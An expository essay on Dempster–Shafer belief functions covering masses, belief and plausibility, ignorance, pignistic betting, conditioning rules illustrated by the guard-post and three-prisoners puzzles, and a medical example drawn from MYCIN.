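# Dempster–Shafer belief functions: ignorance, open and closed worlds, and the class for unknown inputs

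## Assigning belief to sets of hypotheses

The theory of belief functions, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory or evidence theory, is a mathematical framework for representing partial knowledge and combining evidence from several sources. Like probability theory, it measures belief with numbers between 0 and 1. A probability distribution divides one unit of belief among single hypotheses, and the probability of a set is the sum over its members. A belief function is instead built by dividing that unit among sets of hypotheses, so someone whose evidence points to "rain or snow", without favoring either, can assign belief to the pair without splitting it between the two.

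Arthur Dempster laid the groundwork for belief functions in the 1960s, notably in a 1967 paper on upper and lower probabilities, while looking for ways to draw statistical conclusions without prior probabilities. Glenn Shafer extended Dempster's calculus beyond statistics in a 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that he meant to reserve the word "probability" for objective chances and to build a separate theory around the word "belief". From the 1980s, Philippe Smets developed the transferable belief model, a version in which beliefs do not rest on underlying probabilities.

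### Frames and masses

Dempster–Shafer theory starts with a question that has exactly one correct answer and a list of mutually exclusive candidate answers. Shafer called this list the frame of discernment, usually written Ω. The name reflects the need to distinguish the possibilities that the evidence bears on. In Shafer's example, if the evidence suggests an inside job, Sherlock Holmes can use it only if his frame separates insiders from outsiders. People therefore construct a frame from what they know at the time. In *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, Denœux (2021) gives the example of a patient's illness, where the frame can include only the diseases that medicine has identified so far.

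*Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* (Skau, Bowers and colleagues, 2025), a practitioner's guide written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a meteorologist who considers three kinds of weather, so that Ω = {rain, snow, hail}. The power set of Ω, written 2^Ω, is the collection of all its subsets. There are eight: the empty set ∅, three sets with one member (singletons), three pairs, and Ω itself. In general, N hypotheses have 2^N subsets, so ten hypotheses have 1,024. Each subset stands for the proposition that the true answer is one of its members. For example, {rain, snow} means that it will rain or snow, but not both, because the hypotheses exclude each other. A forecaster who wants to allow for a mixture has to add it to Ω as a fourth hypothesis.

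A mass function m assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every subset, under two conditions:

m(∅) = 0, and the sum of m(A) over all A ⊆ Ω equals 1.

The number m(A) is the share of belief that supports A and nothing narrower. The subsets with positive mass are the focal sets. In the forecast that Skau and colleagues use, half of the meteorologist's belief goes to rain outright. A further fifth goes to "rain or snow", with nothing to decide between the two, and the remaining three tenths rule out nothing on the list. In symbols,

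m({rain}) = 0.5, m({rain, snow}) = 0.2, m({rain, snow, hail}) = 0.3,

and the other five subsets get zero.

In *Respecting evidence*, the philosopher Smith (2022) compares assigning belief to cutting a metal rod of unit weight into slices of any length and distributing them over a set of scales with one pan for each non-empty subset. The forecast is a rod cut into three pieces. Six hypotheses already give 63 pans, but Smith argues that using them is never harder than spreading probability over the six hypotheses, and is often easier. If the evidence is that a fair die picked the culprit, one puts 1/6 on each singleton and ignores the rest. If the evidence shows only that the culprit is twice as likely to be a man as a woman, one puts 2/3 on the set of male suspects and 1/3 on the set of female suspects. A probability distribution would need a figure for each man, and there may be no evidence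 to base it on.

Mass on a pair of hypotheses applies to the pair as a whole and should not be read as an even split. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, warns against this misreading using the example of a car whose sensor reports "pedestrian or vehicle" and has a 10% chance of malfunction. The pair receives mass 0.9, and the frame, which also contains "anything else", receives 0.1. This differs from assigning 0.45 to "pedestrian" and 0.45 to "vehicle", because the sensor has provided no support for either one alone. Likewise, the meteorologist's 0.2 on {rain, snow} does not support snow in particular.

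Shafer requires m(∅) = 0. This expresses a closed-world assumption that the true answer is on the list, so no belief can go to "none of these". Denœux grants that this assumption is questionable in fields such as risk analysis, where many industrial disasters came from a scenario nobody had foreseen. Smets dropped the requirement, but we keep it until the case of the three murder suspects, where we discuss what mass on the empty set could mean.

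### Belief and plausibility

Masses are the raw material, and they do not yet give the total support for a proposition. If it rains, then it is certainly true that it rains or snows, so the 0.5 on {rain} ought to count in favor of {rain, snow} as well. The belief in A therefore adds up the mass of everything that implies A:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all non-empty B ⊆ A.

Plausibility adds up the mass of everything compatible with A:

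Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅.

For {rain, snow}, the focal sets inside it are {rain} and {rain, snow} itself, so its belief is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. All three focal sets overlap it, so its plausibility is 1. For {snow}, no focal set lies inside, and belief is zero, while the two larger focal sets overlap it and give a plausibility of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The whole forecast looks like this:

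| Subset | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {rain} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {snow} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {hail} | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| {rain, snow} | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| {rain, hail} | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {snow, hail} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {rain, snow, hail} | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

Belief and plausibility determine each other, since Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). Hail has plausibility 0.3 because its complement, rain or snow, has belief 0.7.

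Unlike probabilities, the beliefs in A and not A need not sum to one. The belief in hail is 0 and the belief in no hail is 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the mass on the whole frame, which the meteorologist has left uncommitted between hail and no hail because the frame is not contained in {hail} or in {rain, snow}. The gap 1 − Bel(A) − Bel(not A) always equals Pl(A) − Bel(A), and its size depends on the proposition. For snow it is 0.5, because the mass on {rain, snow} is also uncommitted.

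This makes it possible to separate disbelief in A from lack of belief in A, which a single probability cannot do. In *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, Dubois defines disbelief as having strong evidence against A, and lack of belief as having no evidence for it. A low probability for A forces a high probability for its negation, so the two states look alike. With belief functions, Bel(A) is near zero in both states, but the plausibility of A differs. Hail, with belief 0 and plausibility 0.3, has a good deal of evidence against it, while a proposition with belief 0 and plausibility 1 has no evidence either way.

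Additivity fails for unions as well. The belief in {rain, snow} is 0.7, but the beliefs in rain and in snow sum to only 0.5. What holds in general is an inequality:

Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A ∩ B),

with matching inequalities for three sets, four sets and so on. Shafer's 1976 book contains a proof that these inequalities, together with Bel(∅) = 0 and Bel(Ω) = 1, pick out exactly the functions that come from some mass function. Smith thinks textbooks make too much of non-additivity, and he seems right. It is a symptom. The real departure from probability is that evidence may attach belief directly to a set with several members, and once it may, the sums stop matching.

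One can also run the calculation backwards and recover the masses from the beliefs. The formula, known as Möbius inversion, alternates signs according to how many members separate A from each of its subsets:

m(A) = the sum over all B ⊆ A of (−1)^(|A| − |B|) · Bel(B),

where |A| is the number of members of A. For the pair {rain, snow} this gives 0.7 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = 0.2. For the whole frame, start with its belief of 1, subtract the beliefs in the three pairs (0.7, 0.5 and 0), add back those in the three singletons (0.5, 0 and 0) and subtract that in the empty set (0). The result is 0.3, as it should be. Only one mass function fits a given belief function, so masses, beliefs and plausibilities are three ways of writing down the same information.

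Skau and colleagues define belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability. The arithmetic allows this, because dividing each mass among the members of its set in any proportions gives every A a probability between Bel(A) and Pl(A). The forecast, for example, could become certainty of rain, or 0.5 for rain, 0.2 for snow and 0.3 for hail. But Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, considers it a serious confusion to treat the two numbers as bounds on a true but poorly known probability. In his model, the belief function is itself the state of opinion. Klawonn and Smets (1992), in *The Dynamic of Belief in the transferable belief model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*, trace most criticisms of the theory's updating rules to the bounds interpretation.

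The two ideas are not mathematically equivalent either. Denœux repeats a counterexample with two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. The lowest possible probability of heads is 1/2 on each toss. The lowest probability of heads on both is 0, and the lowest probability of heads on at least one is no more than 1/2. The inequality above would require this last probability to be at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1. So some sensible sets of probabilities have lower bounds that are not belief functions. The choice of reading makes little difference for a single forecast, but it matters when new evidence arrives, because the two readings prescribe different updates.

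### Ignorance and the uniform prior

If the meteorologist has no instruments, and so no evidence, the vacuous mass function represents this state by assigning all the mass to the frame, m(Ω) = 1. Every proposition other than Ω then has belief 0, and every proposition other than ∅ has plausibility 1. Shafer lists this treatment of ignorance, which allows zero belief in both a proposition and its negation, among the things that drew readers to his book.

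The traditional probabilistic answer is Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives all possibilities the same probability, here 1/3 each, when there is no reason to prefer any of them. One complaint is that it uses the same numbers for very different situations. Dubois compares a die that many throws have shown to be fair with a die that nobody has ever thrown. Both get 1/6 per face, although we know a great deal about the first die and nothing about the second.

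The more damaging complaint is that the probabilities assigned by indifference depend on how the hypotheses are listed. In Dubois's example, someone with no information about life outside Earth assigns 1/2 to life and 1/2 to no life. If the options are instead animal life, only plant life and no life, each gets 1/3, so the probability of life rises to 2/3 without any new evidence. Similarly, splitting snow into wet snow and dry snow lowers the probability of rain from 1/3 to 1/4. The vacuous mass function avoids this problem because it gives rain and snow (wet or dry) belief 0 and plausibility 1 on both the coarse and the fine frame.

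Defenders of the principle of indifference can answer that the choice of frame is part of what one knows, and that one should apply the principle to the finest frame one's knowledge supports. Denœux doubts that a finest frame exists, since one can always divide a possibility further. He also points to cases where no description is better justified than another. In one, someone knows only that the ratio of wine to water in a mixture is between 1/3 and 3. A uniform distribution over that ratio gives a probability of 5/8 that it is at most 2. A uniform distribution over the ratio of water to wine, which also runs from 1/3 to 3, gives the same proposition (water to wine at least 1/2) a probability of 15/16.

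Smets also has a positive argument for the vacuous function. Three slips of paper are labelled A, B and C. Each has a proposition written on it, exactly one of the three propositions is true, and you have not seen any of them. By symmetry, your belief in each is the same number, α. Smets adds that you have no reason to believe "A or B" more or less than C, so that belief is also α. But the belief in "A or B" must be at least the belief in A plus the belief in B, so α ≥ 2α, and α must be zero. A probabilist will object to the added step, since having two slips against one looks like a good reason to believe "A or B" more. The argument is only as strong as the point about splitting, which answers this objection. The number of slips depends on how somebody chose to divide up the possibilities, and an ignorant person has no evidence that the division corresponds to anything.

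In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) likewise holds that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance, in which every outcome that might or might not occur has the same degree of belief as each of its parts. With three hypotheses, each pair would need the same probability as each of its two members. This would make every hypothesis's probability zero, but the three must sum to one.

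I take these arguments to be convincing about what a uniform distribution fails to express.

 They leave open how an ignorant person should act, and a person who has to act needs odds of some kind.

### Betting

The best-known case for probabilities comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued that anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose the meteorologist uses the beliefs in the forecast as prices for tickets that pay $1 if a proposition comes true, and will buy or sell at those prices. An opponent sells the meteorologist a "rain or snow" ticket for 70 cents, then buys a rain ticket for 50 cents and a snow ticket for nothing. Whatever the weather, the payouts cancel and the meteorologist loses 20 cents.

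Smets accepts the argument for bets and denies that it reaches beliefs. He separates a credal level, where people hold beliefs, from a pignistic level (from the Latin *pignus*, a wager), where they make decisions. Belief functions belong to the first. When a decision comes due, one converts the belief function into a probability by sharing each set's mass equally among its members. In a closed world the pignistic probability of a single hypothesis ω is

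BetP(ω) = the sum of m(A)/|A| over all A that contain ω.

Rain gets its own 0.5, half of the 0.2 and a third of the 0.3, which makes 0.7. Snow gets 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and hail gets 0.1. The result is an ordinary probability, so adding these values gives the probabilities of the other sets: 0.9 for rain or snow, 0.8 for rain or hail, 0.3 for snow or hail, 1 for the whole frame and 0 for the empty set.

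Smets derives equal shares from an example. Two friends toss a fair coin to decide who will visit you tonight, and you want to have the right drink in the house. You could work out betting odds for each friend's order and average them, or you could average your beliefs first and then work out the odds. Smets requires both methods to give the same odds. If relabeling the hypotheses must also change nothing and impossible events must get probability zero, equal sharing is the only rule that meets all three requirements. Dubois identifies it with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

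Other ways to extract a probability can give different results. Dubois considers someone with belief 0.4 that a coin will land heads and 0.1 that it will land tails. The maximum entropy method, which picks the most even distribution that the beliefs permit, returns 0.5 for each side, so the result no longer shows that the person favors heads. The pignistic rule returns 0.65 for heads and 0.35 for tails.

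But equal sharing applies the principle of indifference inside each focal set, so the result again depends on the frame. If snow is split into wet and dry once more, the 0.2 is shared among three hypotheses and the 0.3 among four, so the pignistic probability of rain falls from 0.7 to about 0.64. The belief and plausibility of rain stay at 0.5 and 1.

Smets acknowledges that betting odds depend on the frame, the set of alternatives being considered. He describes a guard at a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, the first means that circuit C is in one of two states, and the second means that circuit D is in one of three. The guard knows nothing else about either circuit, so both beliefs are vacuous, and the betting odds are 1/2 on state C1 and 1/3 on state D1. On the next page he reads that C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1. If he had represented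 his beliefs as probabilities, he would now have to revise one of the two numbers, with no basis for choosing which. In Smets's model, his beliefs in C1 and D1 were both already zero, so they are equal, as beliefs in equivalent propositions should be. The odds differ because the two bets have different frames.

That looks like an invitation to the same sure loss as before, since an opponent could sell the guard a ticket on C1 for 1/2 and buy one on D1 for 1/3. Smets's definition of a betting frame can prevent this loss. The frame consists of the options on which one can place stakes independently, and nobody can stake independently on two propositions known to be equivalent. A guard facing both bets at once would therefore need a single frame for them, and hence a single price. Which frame to use remains a matter of judgment, so the pignistic rule limits the problem of the uniform prior to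 the moment of decision but does not solve it. The arbitrary part affects the bet but never enters the stored beliefs, which later evidence will update.

### Special cases

Several older ways of handling uncertainty are special cases of mass functions. If every focal set is a singleton, belief and plausibility are equal, and the belief function is an ordinary probability. If a single focal set has mass 1, the mass function represents the knowledge that the truth lies in that set and nothing more. Engineers reason this way when they know only that a quantity lies in some interval.

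In a third case, the focal sets are nested, each inside the next. The weather forecast is an example, since {rain} lies inside {rain, snow}, which lies inside the whole frame. When the focal sets are nested, the plausibility of any set is the largest plausibility among its members. Snow has plausibility 0.5 and hail has 0.3, so "snow or hail" has 0.5, as in the table. Similarly, the belief in "A and B" is the smaller of the beliefs in A and in B. These are the rules of possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh developed from his work on fuzzy sets.

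Nesting also means that the plausibilities of the single hypotheses determine everything else. When these are sorted in descending order (1 for rain, 0.5 for snow, 0.3 for hail), the masses are the differences between successive values, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, plus the last value, 0.3.

The shortcut fails when the focal sets are not nested. A forecast that assigns mass 0.4 to {rain, snow} and 0.6 to {snow, hail} gives rain a plausibility of 0.4 and hail 0.6, but "rain or hail" has plausibility 1 because both focal sets overlap it. Denœux notes that combining nested mass functions from two sources generally produces one that is not nested.

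## The guard at three posts: where masses come from and how they are revised

In the weather example, the masses were just the meteorologist's judgment. In a puzzle by Smets, they come from a random draw, which is a firmer basis, and the problem is how to revise them when new information arrives.

An army camp has three guard posts, and exactly one will be occupied tonight. An officer picks one of three soldiers, each with probability 1/3. Soldier 1 always goes to post 1 or post 2, soldier 2 may go to any of the three, and soldier 3 always goes to post 1. Before the officer picks, each soldier writes down where he will go if chosen. An attacker knows all of this except whom the officer picked and what the soldiers wrote. Smets (2013) asks what the attacker should believe about which post will be occupied, in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*,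 a 1990 paper that reappeared online in 2013.

### From a random draw to masses

If soldier 1 is on duty, the attacker can conclude that the guard is at post 1 or post 2, and nothing narrower. This has probability 1/3, so the set {1, 2} receives mass 1/3. The same reasoning for the other two soldiers gives

m({1}) = m({1, 2}) = m({1, 2, 3}) = 1/3.

Post 1 has belief 1/3, because only soldier 3 is bound to go there, and plausibility 1, because any of the three might. Posts 2 and 3 both have belief 0, with plausibilities 2/3 and 1/3.

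This is an instance of a construction that Dempster introduced in 1967. It uses two sets. The first, X, has a known probability distribution P (here X is the set of soldiers). The second, Y, is the frame of interest, here the posts. A multivalued mapping M assigns to each x in X a subset M(x) of Y, containing the answers that remain possible if x is the case. The masses, beliefs and plausibilities on Y are then

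m(A) = P({x : M(x) = A}),

Bel(A) = P({x : M(x) ≠ ∅ and M(x) ⊆ A}),

Pl(A) = P({x : M(x) ∩ A ≠ ∅}).

The three masses in the puzzle are probabilities, but they are probabilities of soldiers, not of posts.

Testimony fits the same pattern. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, his contribution to a 1992 journal debate, Shafer imagines that a woman named Betty tells him a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, 90% of witnesses like her are reliable. Here X contains "reliable" and "unreliable". If Betty is reliable, the tree fell, and if she is not, it may or may not have fallen. So "the tree fell" gets mass 0.9 and the whole frame gets 0.1.

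### Post 2 is empty

The attacker now sees that nobody is at post 2, so the guard is at post 1 or post 3. Dempster's conditioning moves each mass to the part of its set that is still possible:

| Soldier | Mass | Possible posts before | Possible posts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | {1, 2} | {1} |
| 2 | 1/3 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 3} |
| 3 | 1/3 | {1} | {1} |

The set {1} now has mass 2/3 and {1, 3} has 1/3. Post 1 therefore has belief 2/3 and plausibility 1. For any proposition A and any new information B, the rule is

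Bel(A given B) = [Bel(A ∪ not B) − Bel(not B)] / [1 − Bel(not B)],

Pl(A given B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(B).

The denominators differ from 1 only if some focal set lies entirely outside B. The rule then discards that set's mass and rescales the rest, whereas Smets's open-world version leaves that mass on the empty set. Here every soldier might be somewhere other than post 2, so both denominators are 1.

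The other method assumes that the guard's location has a probability distribution that the attacker does not know. Suppose soldier 1 chooses post 1 with probability a, and soldier 2 chooses posts 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities b₁, b₂ and b₃. By ordinary conditional probability,

P(post 1 given that post 2 is empty) = (1 + a + b₁) / (1 + a + b₁ + b₃).

The attacker calculates this for every choice of a and the b's and keeps the extremes. The highest value is 1, when soldier 2 never goes to post 3. The lowest is 1/2, when soldier 1 always goes to post 2 and soldier 2 always goes to post 3. In that case the empty post shows that soldier 1 is not on duty, and soldiers 2 and 3 are equally likely. The interval for post 1 is therefore 1/2 to 1, instead of 2/3 to 1.

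Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, also first published in 1990, give a formula for the extremes that applies whenever Bel(B) is positive:

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / [Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(not A ∩ B)],

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / [Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(not A ∩ B)].

For post 1 the lower value is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. The result is provably always another belief function, and several people found the formula independently, including Dempster in 1967. *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) calls this method credal conditioning. The interval from credal conditioning always contains the one from Dempster's conditioning.

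Unlike the other method, Dempster's conditioning leaves each soldier's probability at 1/3 after the attacker has looked. Fagin and Halpern show that this amounts to an extra assumption that whoever makes the choice picks something inside B whenever he can. In the puzzle, soldiers 1 and 2 would then never go to post 2, so a = 1 and b₂ = 0. The formula above becomes (2 + b₁)/3, which ranges from 2/3 to 1, the same interval that Dempster's conditioning gives.

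This assumption is true in a version of the story that Smets considers, where post 2 is inaccessible and the soldiers know it before they choose. Soldier 1 then has to go to post 1, and a probabilist can accept a belief of 2/3. The dispute is about the attacker who merely finds post 2 empty. Smets gives this attacker the same belief, although he agrees that the two situations differ and that later information can make the beliefs differ. Suppose the attacker learns that soldier 2 had decided against post 3 if soldier 1 wrote down post 1. If post 2 was closed, soldier 1 must have written down post 1, so soldier 2 did too, and the guard is certainly at post 1. If post 2 was merely empty, soldier 1 may have written down post 2 and not been picked. Soldier 2 could then still be at post 3, so the belief in post 1 stays at 2/3.

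### Levi's objection

In 1983, the philosopher Isaac Levi objected to leaving the first set of probabilities unchanged. He argued that anyone who accepts probabilities for both soldiers and posts has to justify the claim that seeing an empty post gives no evidence about which soldier is on duty.

In the puzzle that claim is hard to justify. Soldier 3 never goes to post 2, but the others might. After the observation, soldier 3's probability is 1/(2 + a − b₂), which is greater than 1/3 unless the other two soldiers were certain to avoid post 2. The soldiers' notes can take six forms, and any of the three soldiers could be on duty, which makes 18 cases. Five of these put the guard at post 2. Of the remaining 13, soldier 1 is on duty in three, soldier 2 in four and soldier 3 in six. Someone who considered all 18 equally likely would now give soldier 3 a probability of 6/13 and post 1 a probability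 of 11/13.

Smets replies that these counts are irrelevant because nobody has assigned probabilities to the cases. The officer's draw has probabilities but the soldiers' choices do not, so there is no joint distribution to condition. Smets concedes that Levi would be right if such a distribution existed.

An example from Smets's later survey makes his position more appealing. One circuit in a machine has failed, and your beliefs are 0.4 that it came from factory A and 0.6 that it came from factory B. You learn that A's circuits are green and B's are white or pink, and then a sensor reports that the broken circuit is not pink. Smets sees no reason to change your belief in A. A Bayesian who had divided the 0.6 equally between white and pink would raise A to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. That increase depends on the equal division, which no evidence supports.

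But the lack of a basis for 0.57 does not justify keeping 0.4. The sensor's report is almost worthless if factory B makes hardly any pink circuits, and it nearly rules out factory B if almost all of its circuits are pink. Someone who does not know the proportion therefore seems entitled only to a range, which credal conditioning puts at 0.4 to 1. Smets replies that proportions in B's output are irrelevant because no random selection produced this broken circuit. The disagreement is about whether there is an unknown chance here at all.

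*Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) traces the disagreement to the same source. Belief functions do not condition on the parts of the evidence that lack probabilities, so two situations can produce the same belief function but have different Bayesian answers. For example, if soldiers choose evenly among the posts open to them, the probability of post 1 is 5/6 when post 2 is closed and 11/13 when it is open but empty. Dempster's conditioning gives the interval from 2/3 to 1 in both cases.

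### Three readings of the same number

Before looking, the attacker has belief 1/3 in post 1. That number has at least three interpretations, and they do not all support the same rule.

On the lower bound reading, the guard has an unknown probability of at least 1/3 of being at post 1. Credal conditioning is then the right rule, because an unknown probability is updated like a known one. Smets agrees that anyone who holds this view should use it. If the attacker returned every night and counted only the nights when post 2 was empty, the guard might be at post 1 on just half of them, so 2/3 is not a safe lower bound on the frequency.

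Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, proposes that a belief is a probability of provability. Each soldier corresponds to a small logical theory, such as "the guard is at post 1 or post 2", and the belief in a proposition is the total probability of the theories that prove it. Only soldier 3's theory proves that the guard is at post 1, so the belief that he is there is 1/3. When the attacker sees that post 2 is empty, this fact becomes an extra axiom in every theory. Soldier 1's theory now also proves that the guard is at post 1, and the belief rises to 2/3. Dempster's conditioning consists of adding the axiom, dropping any theory it contradicts, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

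Smets points out that one might instead condition on the event that the new information was already provable. This gives the geometric rule, which divides Bel(A ∩ B) by Bel(B). Only soldier 3's habits guarantee that post 2 is empty, so under this rule the attacker would become certain that the guard is at post 1, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from seeing that post 2 is empty.

Pearl doubts that people often want probabilities of provability. A technician cares much more about how likely a component is to be faulty than about how likely the evidence is to prove it faulty. Pearl finds a more natural use in planning a construction project, where a manager might ask how likely it is that shortages will force a design change. But a contradiction there means that no schedule will work. This can happen, so one cannot discard it and rescale the remaining probabilities. He found only one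 example that justified both the question and the rescaling, in which someone asks, years after the project ended, how likely it is that a past decision was forced.

Shafer and Smets hold a third view, that a belief measures justified support. One third of the attacker's belief supports post 1, and another third supports "post 1 or post 2" without favoring either. Once post 2 is ruled out, that second share transfers to post 1. Dempster's conditioning is this transfer, which gave the transferable belief model its name.

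Smets and Shafer disagree about how far to keep probability out of belief functions. Unlike Smets, Shafer keeps it for the first set, so that people can compare their evidence with cases where the frequencies are known. In Betty's story, 0.9 is the frequency of reliable witnesses, but no comparable class of occasions gives the fallen tree a probability. Shafer therefore rejects the lower bound reading, remarking "There is no P(A)". He is also uneasy about provability, since listening to such witnesses all his life would not prove, 90% of the time, that a tree had fallen on his car. Pearl asks why anyone would settle for less than the probability of truth, and Shafer answers that sometimes nobody can construct a convincing one.

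Shafer's account also creates a difficulty for the guard puzzle. He distinguishes links between the two sets that hold on a single occasion from links that hold permanently. Betty's reliability bears on the tree only because of what she happened to say that day, whereas the soldiers' habits hold every night and the officer's draw partly determines where the guard stands. Discussing another puzzle with a permanent link, Shafer says that one is then essentially dealing with probability bounds. By that standard, the attacker should answer "1/2 to 1", and Smets's puzzle better illustrates the view he opposes than his own.

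Some people who use Dempster's rule have also defended the lower bound reading. In *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992) interpret the whole calculus in terms of classical probability, with intervals representing what is unknown. In their model, a belief is both a probability of provability and a lower bound on a probability. Shafer objects that the model needs probabilities for things like the fallen tree, for which there is no evidence.

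### Mixing the readings

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, argue that many of the problems people had found with belief functions come from confusing two views of them. If a belief function is a generalized probability, it makes sense to update it when one learns something. If it represents evidence, it turns a prior probability into a new one, and it makes sense to combine it with other evidence by Dempster's rule. The mistake is to write down bounds on a probability and then revise them with Dempster's rule, which is designed for evidence.

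The standard example is the three prisoners puzzle. The authorities have pardoned one of the prisoners a, b and c, chosen at random, and will execute the other two. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. If the pardon went to b or c, the jailer had no choice. If it went to a, he could have named either b or c, and nobody knows how he would choose. If he names b with probability α in that case, then a's chance of a pardon, given the answer, is α/(1 + α). This is 1/3 if the jailer chooses evenly (α = 1/2), and it ranges from 0 to 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1.

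Credal conditioning returns this range. Dempster's conditioning gives exactly 1/2, the value for a jailer who names b whenever he can. Pearl finds it mysterious that complete ignorance of the jailer's habits should produce a precise answer. If the jailer names c instead, the answer is again 1/2, but that is the value for a jailer who names c whenever he can, and no jailer can have both habits.

So prisoner a's belief in a pardon rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. Pearl objects that this violates what he calls the sandwich principle, under which a person's present degree of belief should lie between the degree they would have on learning B and the degree they would have on learning not B. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter tosses a fair coin and guesses ham on heads and turkey on tails, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Neither side of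 the coin guarantees a win, so Paul's belief in winning is 0. Once he learns which sandwich Mary made, one side does guarantee a win, and his belief rises to 1/2. If Paul acted on these beliefs, he would pay to find out what was in the sandwich, even though he knows in advance that either answer will raise his belief to 1/2.

Smets's separation of belief from betting resolves this example, because the pignistic probability that Paul wins is 1/2 both before and after he learns the filling. It does not resolve the prisoner's case, because his pignistic probability also rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the jailer gives. He could therefore sell a ticket on his own pardon at 1/3 and then buy it back at 1/2, for a certain loss.

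Shafer argues that the jailer's information is biased, because prisoner a remains among the possible victims whichever name the jailer gives. Dempster's rule requires evidence free of systematic bias. A Bayesian who conditions on "b will die" instead of "the jailer said that b will die" makes the same mistake and also gets 1/2. This is a fair defense of the rule, but the requirement is hard for users to check. Most people who revise a belief function have no description of how their information reached them, and they can't tell from the formula when the requirement fails.

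Credal conditioning also has problems. Fagin and Halpern prove that it satisfies half of the sandwich principle. If belief in A would be at least some amount after learning B, and also after learning not B, it is already at least that amount. The other half fails, because prisoner a starts with a belief of exactly 1/3 in his pardon, and hearing either name lowers it to 0, with a plausibility of 1/2. The order of information can also matter. Conditioning on B and then on C may give a different result from conditioning on both at once, because only the new bounds remain after the first step, and they admit some distributions that the first step had excluded. Dempster's conditioning gives the same result in either order. Shafer does not think order should be irrelevant in general, since information in real life arrives in a particular sequence. Pearl adds that the credal bounds are often too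 wide to be informative, and that the rule does not specify what to do with uncertain evidence.

Pearl also doubts that belief functions can represent much of what experts know, which often takes the form of conditional statements. Suppose A implies B with certainty 0.9, and not A implies B with certainty 0.7. Intuitively, belief in B should be at least 0.7, whether or not A is true. The usual encoding assigns mass 0.9 to "not A, or B" and 0.7 to "A, or B". B follows only when both statements hold, so combining the two independent sources gives a belief in B of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Pearl concludes that belief functions are mainly useful for pooling evidence that will eventually update an ordinary probability. Even then, he notes, one can multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by its plausibility and rescale, without tracking masses on larger sets.

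Smets (2013), in *About Updating*, a paper from 1991, accepts that no single rule is right for every problem. He imagines an election with five candidates, a to e, and 100 voters who have narrowed their choices without always settling on one person:

| Candidates still under consideration | Voters |
|---|---|
| a only | 5 |
| a, b | 8 |
| a, b, c | 15 |
| b, c, d | 21 |
| a, b, c, d | 29 |
| d, e | 22 |

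Candidates a and b then die in a car accident. Suppose the 13 voters with no candidate left stay home and the others choose among the survivors on their lists. Dempster's conditioning is correct here, and it puts the share of the vote for d or e between 22/87 and 72/87, or 25% to 83%. If instead everyone who had listed a or b stays home, only the last 22 voters remain. The geometric rule describes this case and gives d and e 100% of the vote.

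Before the accident, one could have asked what share of the votes for c, d or e would go to d or e. Credal conditioning gives a range of 25% to 100%, because the voters considering c may all end up choosing a or b. The accident is like closing post 2, since it changes what people do. The question asked beforehand is like that of the attacker, who looks at post 2 after the guard has made his choice.

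## The jaundice patient: combining evidence about groups of diseases

Conditioning is enough when the evidence is certain, as with the sight of an empty guard post, but medical findings are rarely so conclusive. A doctor usually has several weak findings, each pointing to a different group of diseases, and must combine them. Gordon and Shortliffe (1984) work through such a case in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*. Shortliffe had developed MYCIN, an expert system that used if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind an infection. MYCIN attached a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 to each conclusion, and its formulas for combining these numbers were ad hoc. Gordon and Shortliffe wanted to know whether belief functions would do better.

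Their patient has cholestatic jaundice, which results from poor bile flow. The frame contains four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. The real list is longer, as they acknowledge.

### Evidence for a group

Hepatitis and cirrhosis are diseases of the liver itself, while gallstones and pancreatic cancer obstruct the bile ducts outside it. A scan that shows no obstruction would suggest liver disease, but it would look much the same with hepatitis or cirrhosis, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Gordon and Shortliffe suppose that such a finding has strength 0.6, so the set {hepatitis, cirrhosis} gets mass 0.6. The remaining 0.4 goes to the whole frame and not to gallstones or cancer, because nobody has seen any sign of a stone or a tumor.

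MYCIN had the same problem with bacteria. A laboratory stain can show that an organism is gram-negative, which narrows the list to a large family without favoring any member. MYCIN's rules instead listed individual organisms, each with its own certainty factor, and Gordon and Shortliffe admit that these factors rested "more on guesswork than on solid data". The detail was often unnecessary, because a doctor who is fairly sure that the organism comes from the gut can choose antibiotics without knowing which gut organism it is.

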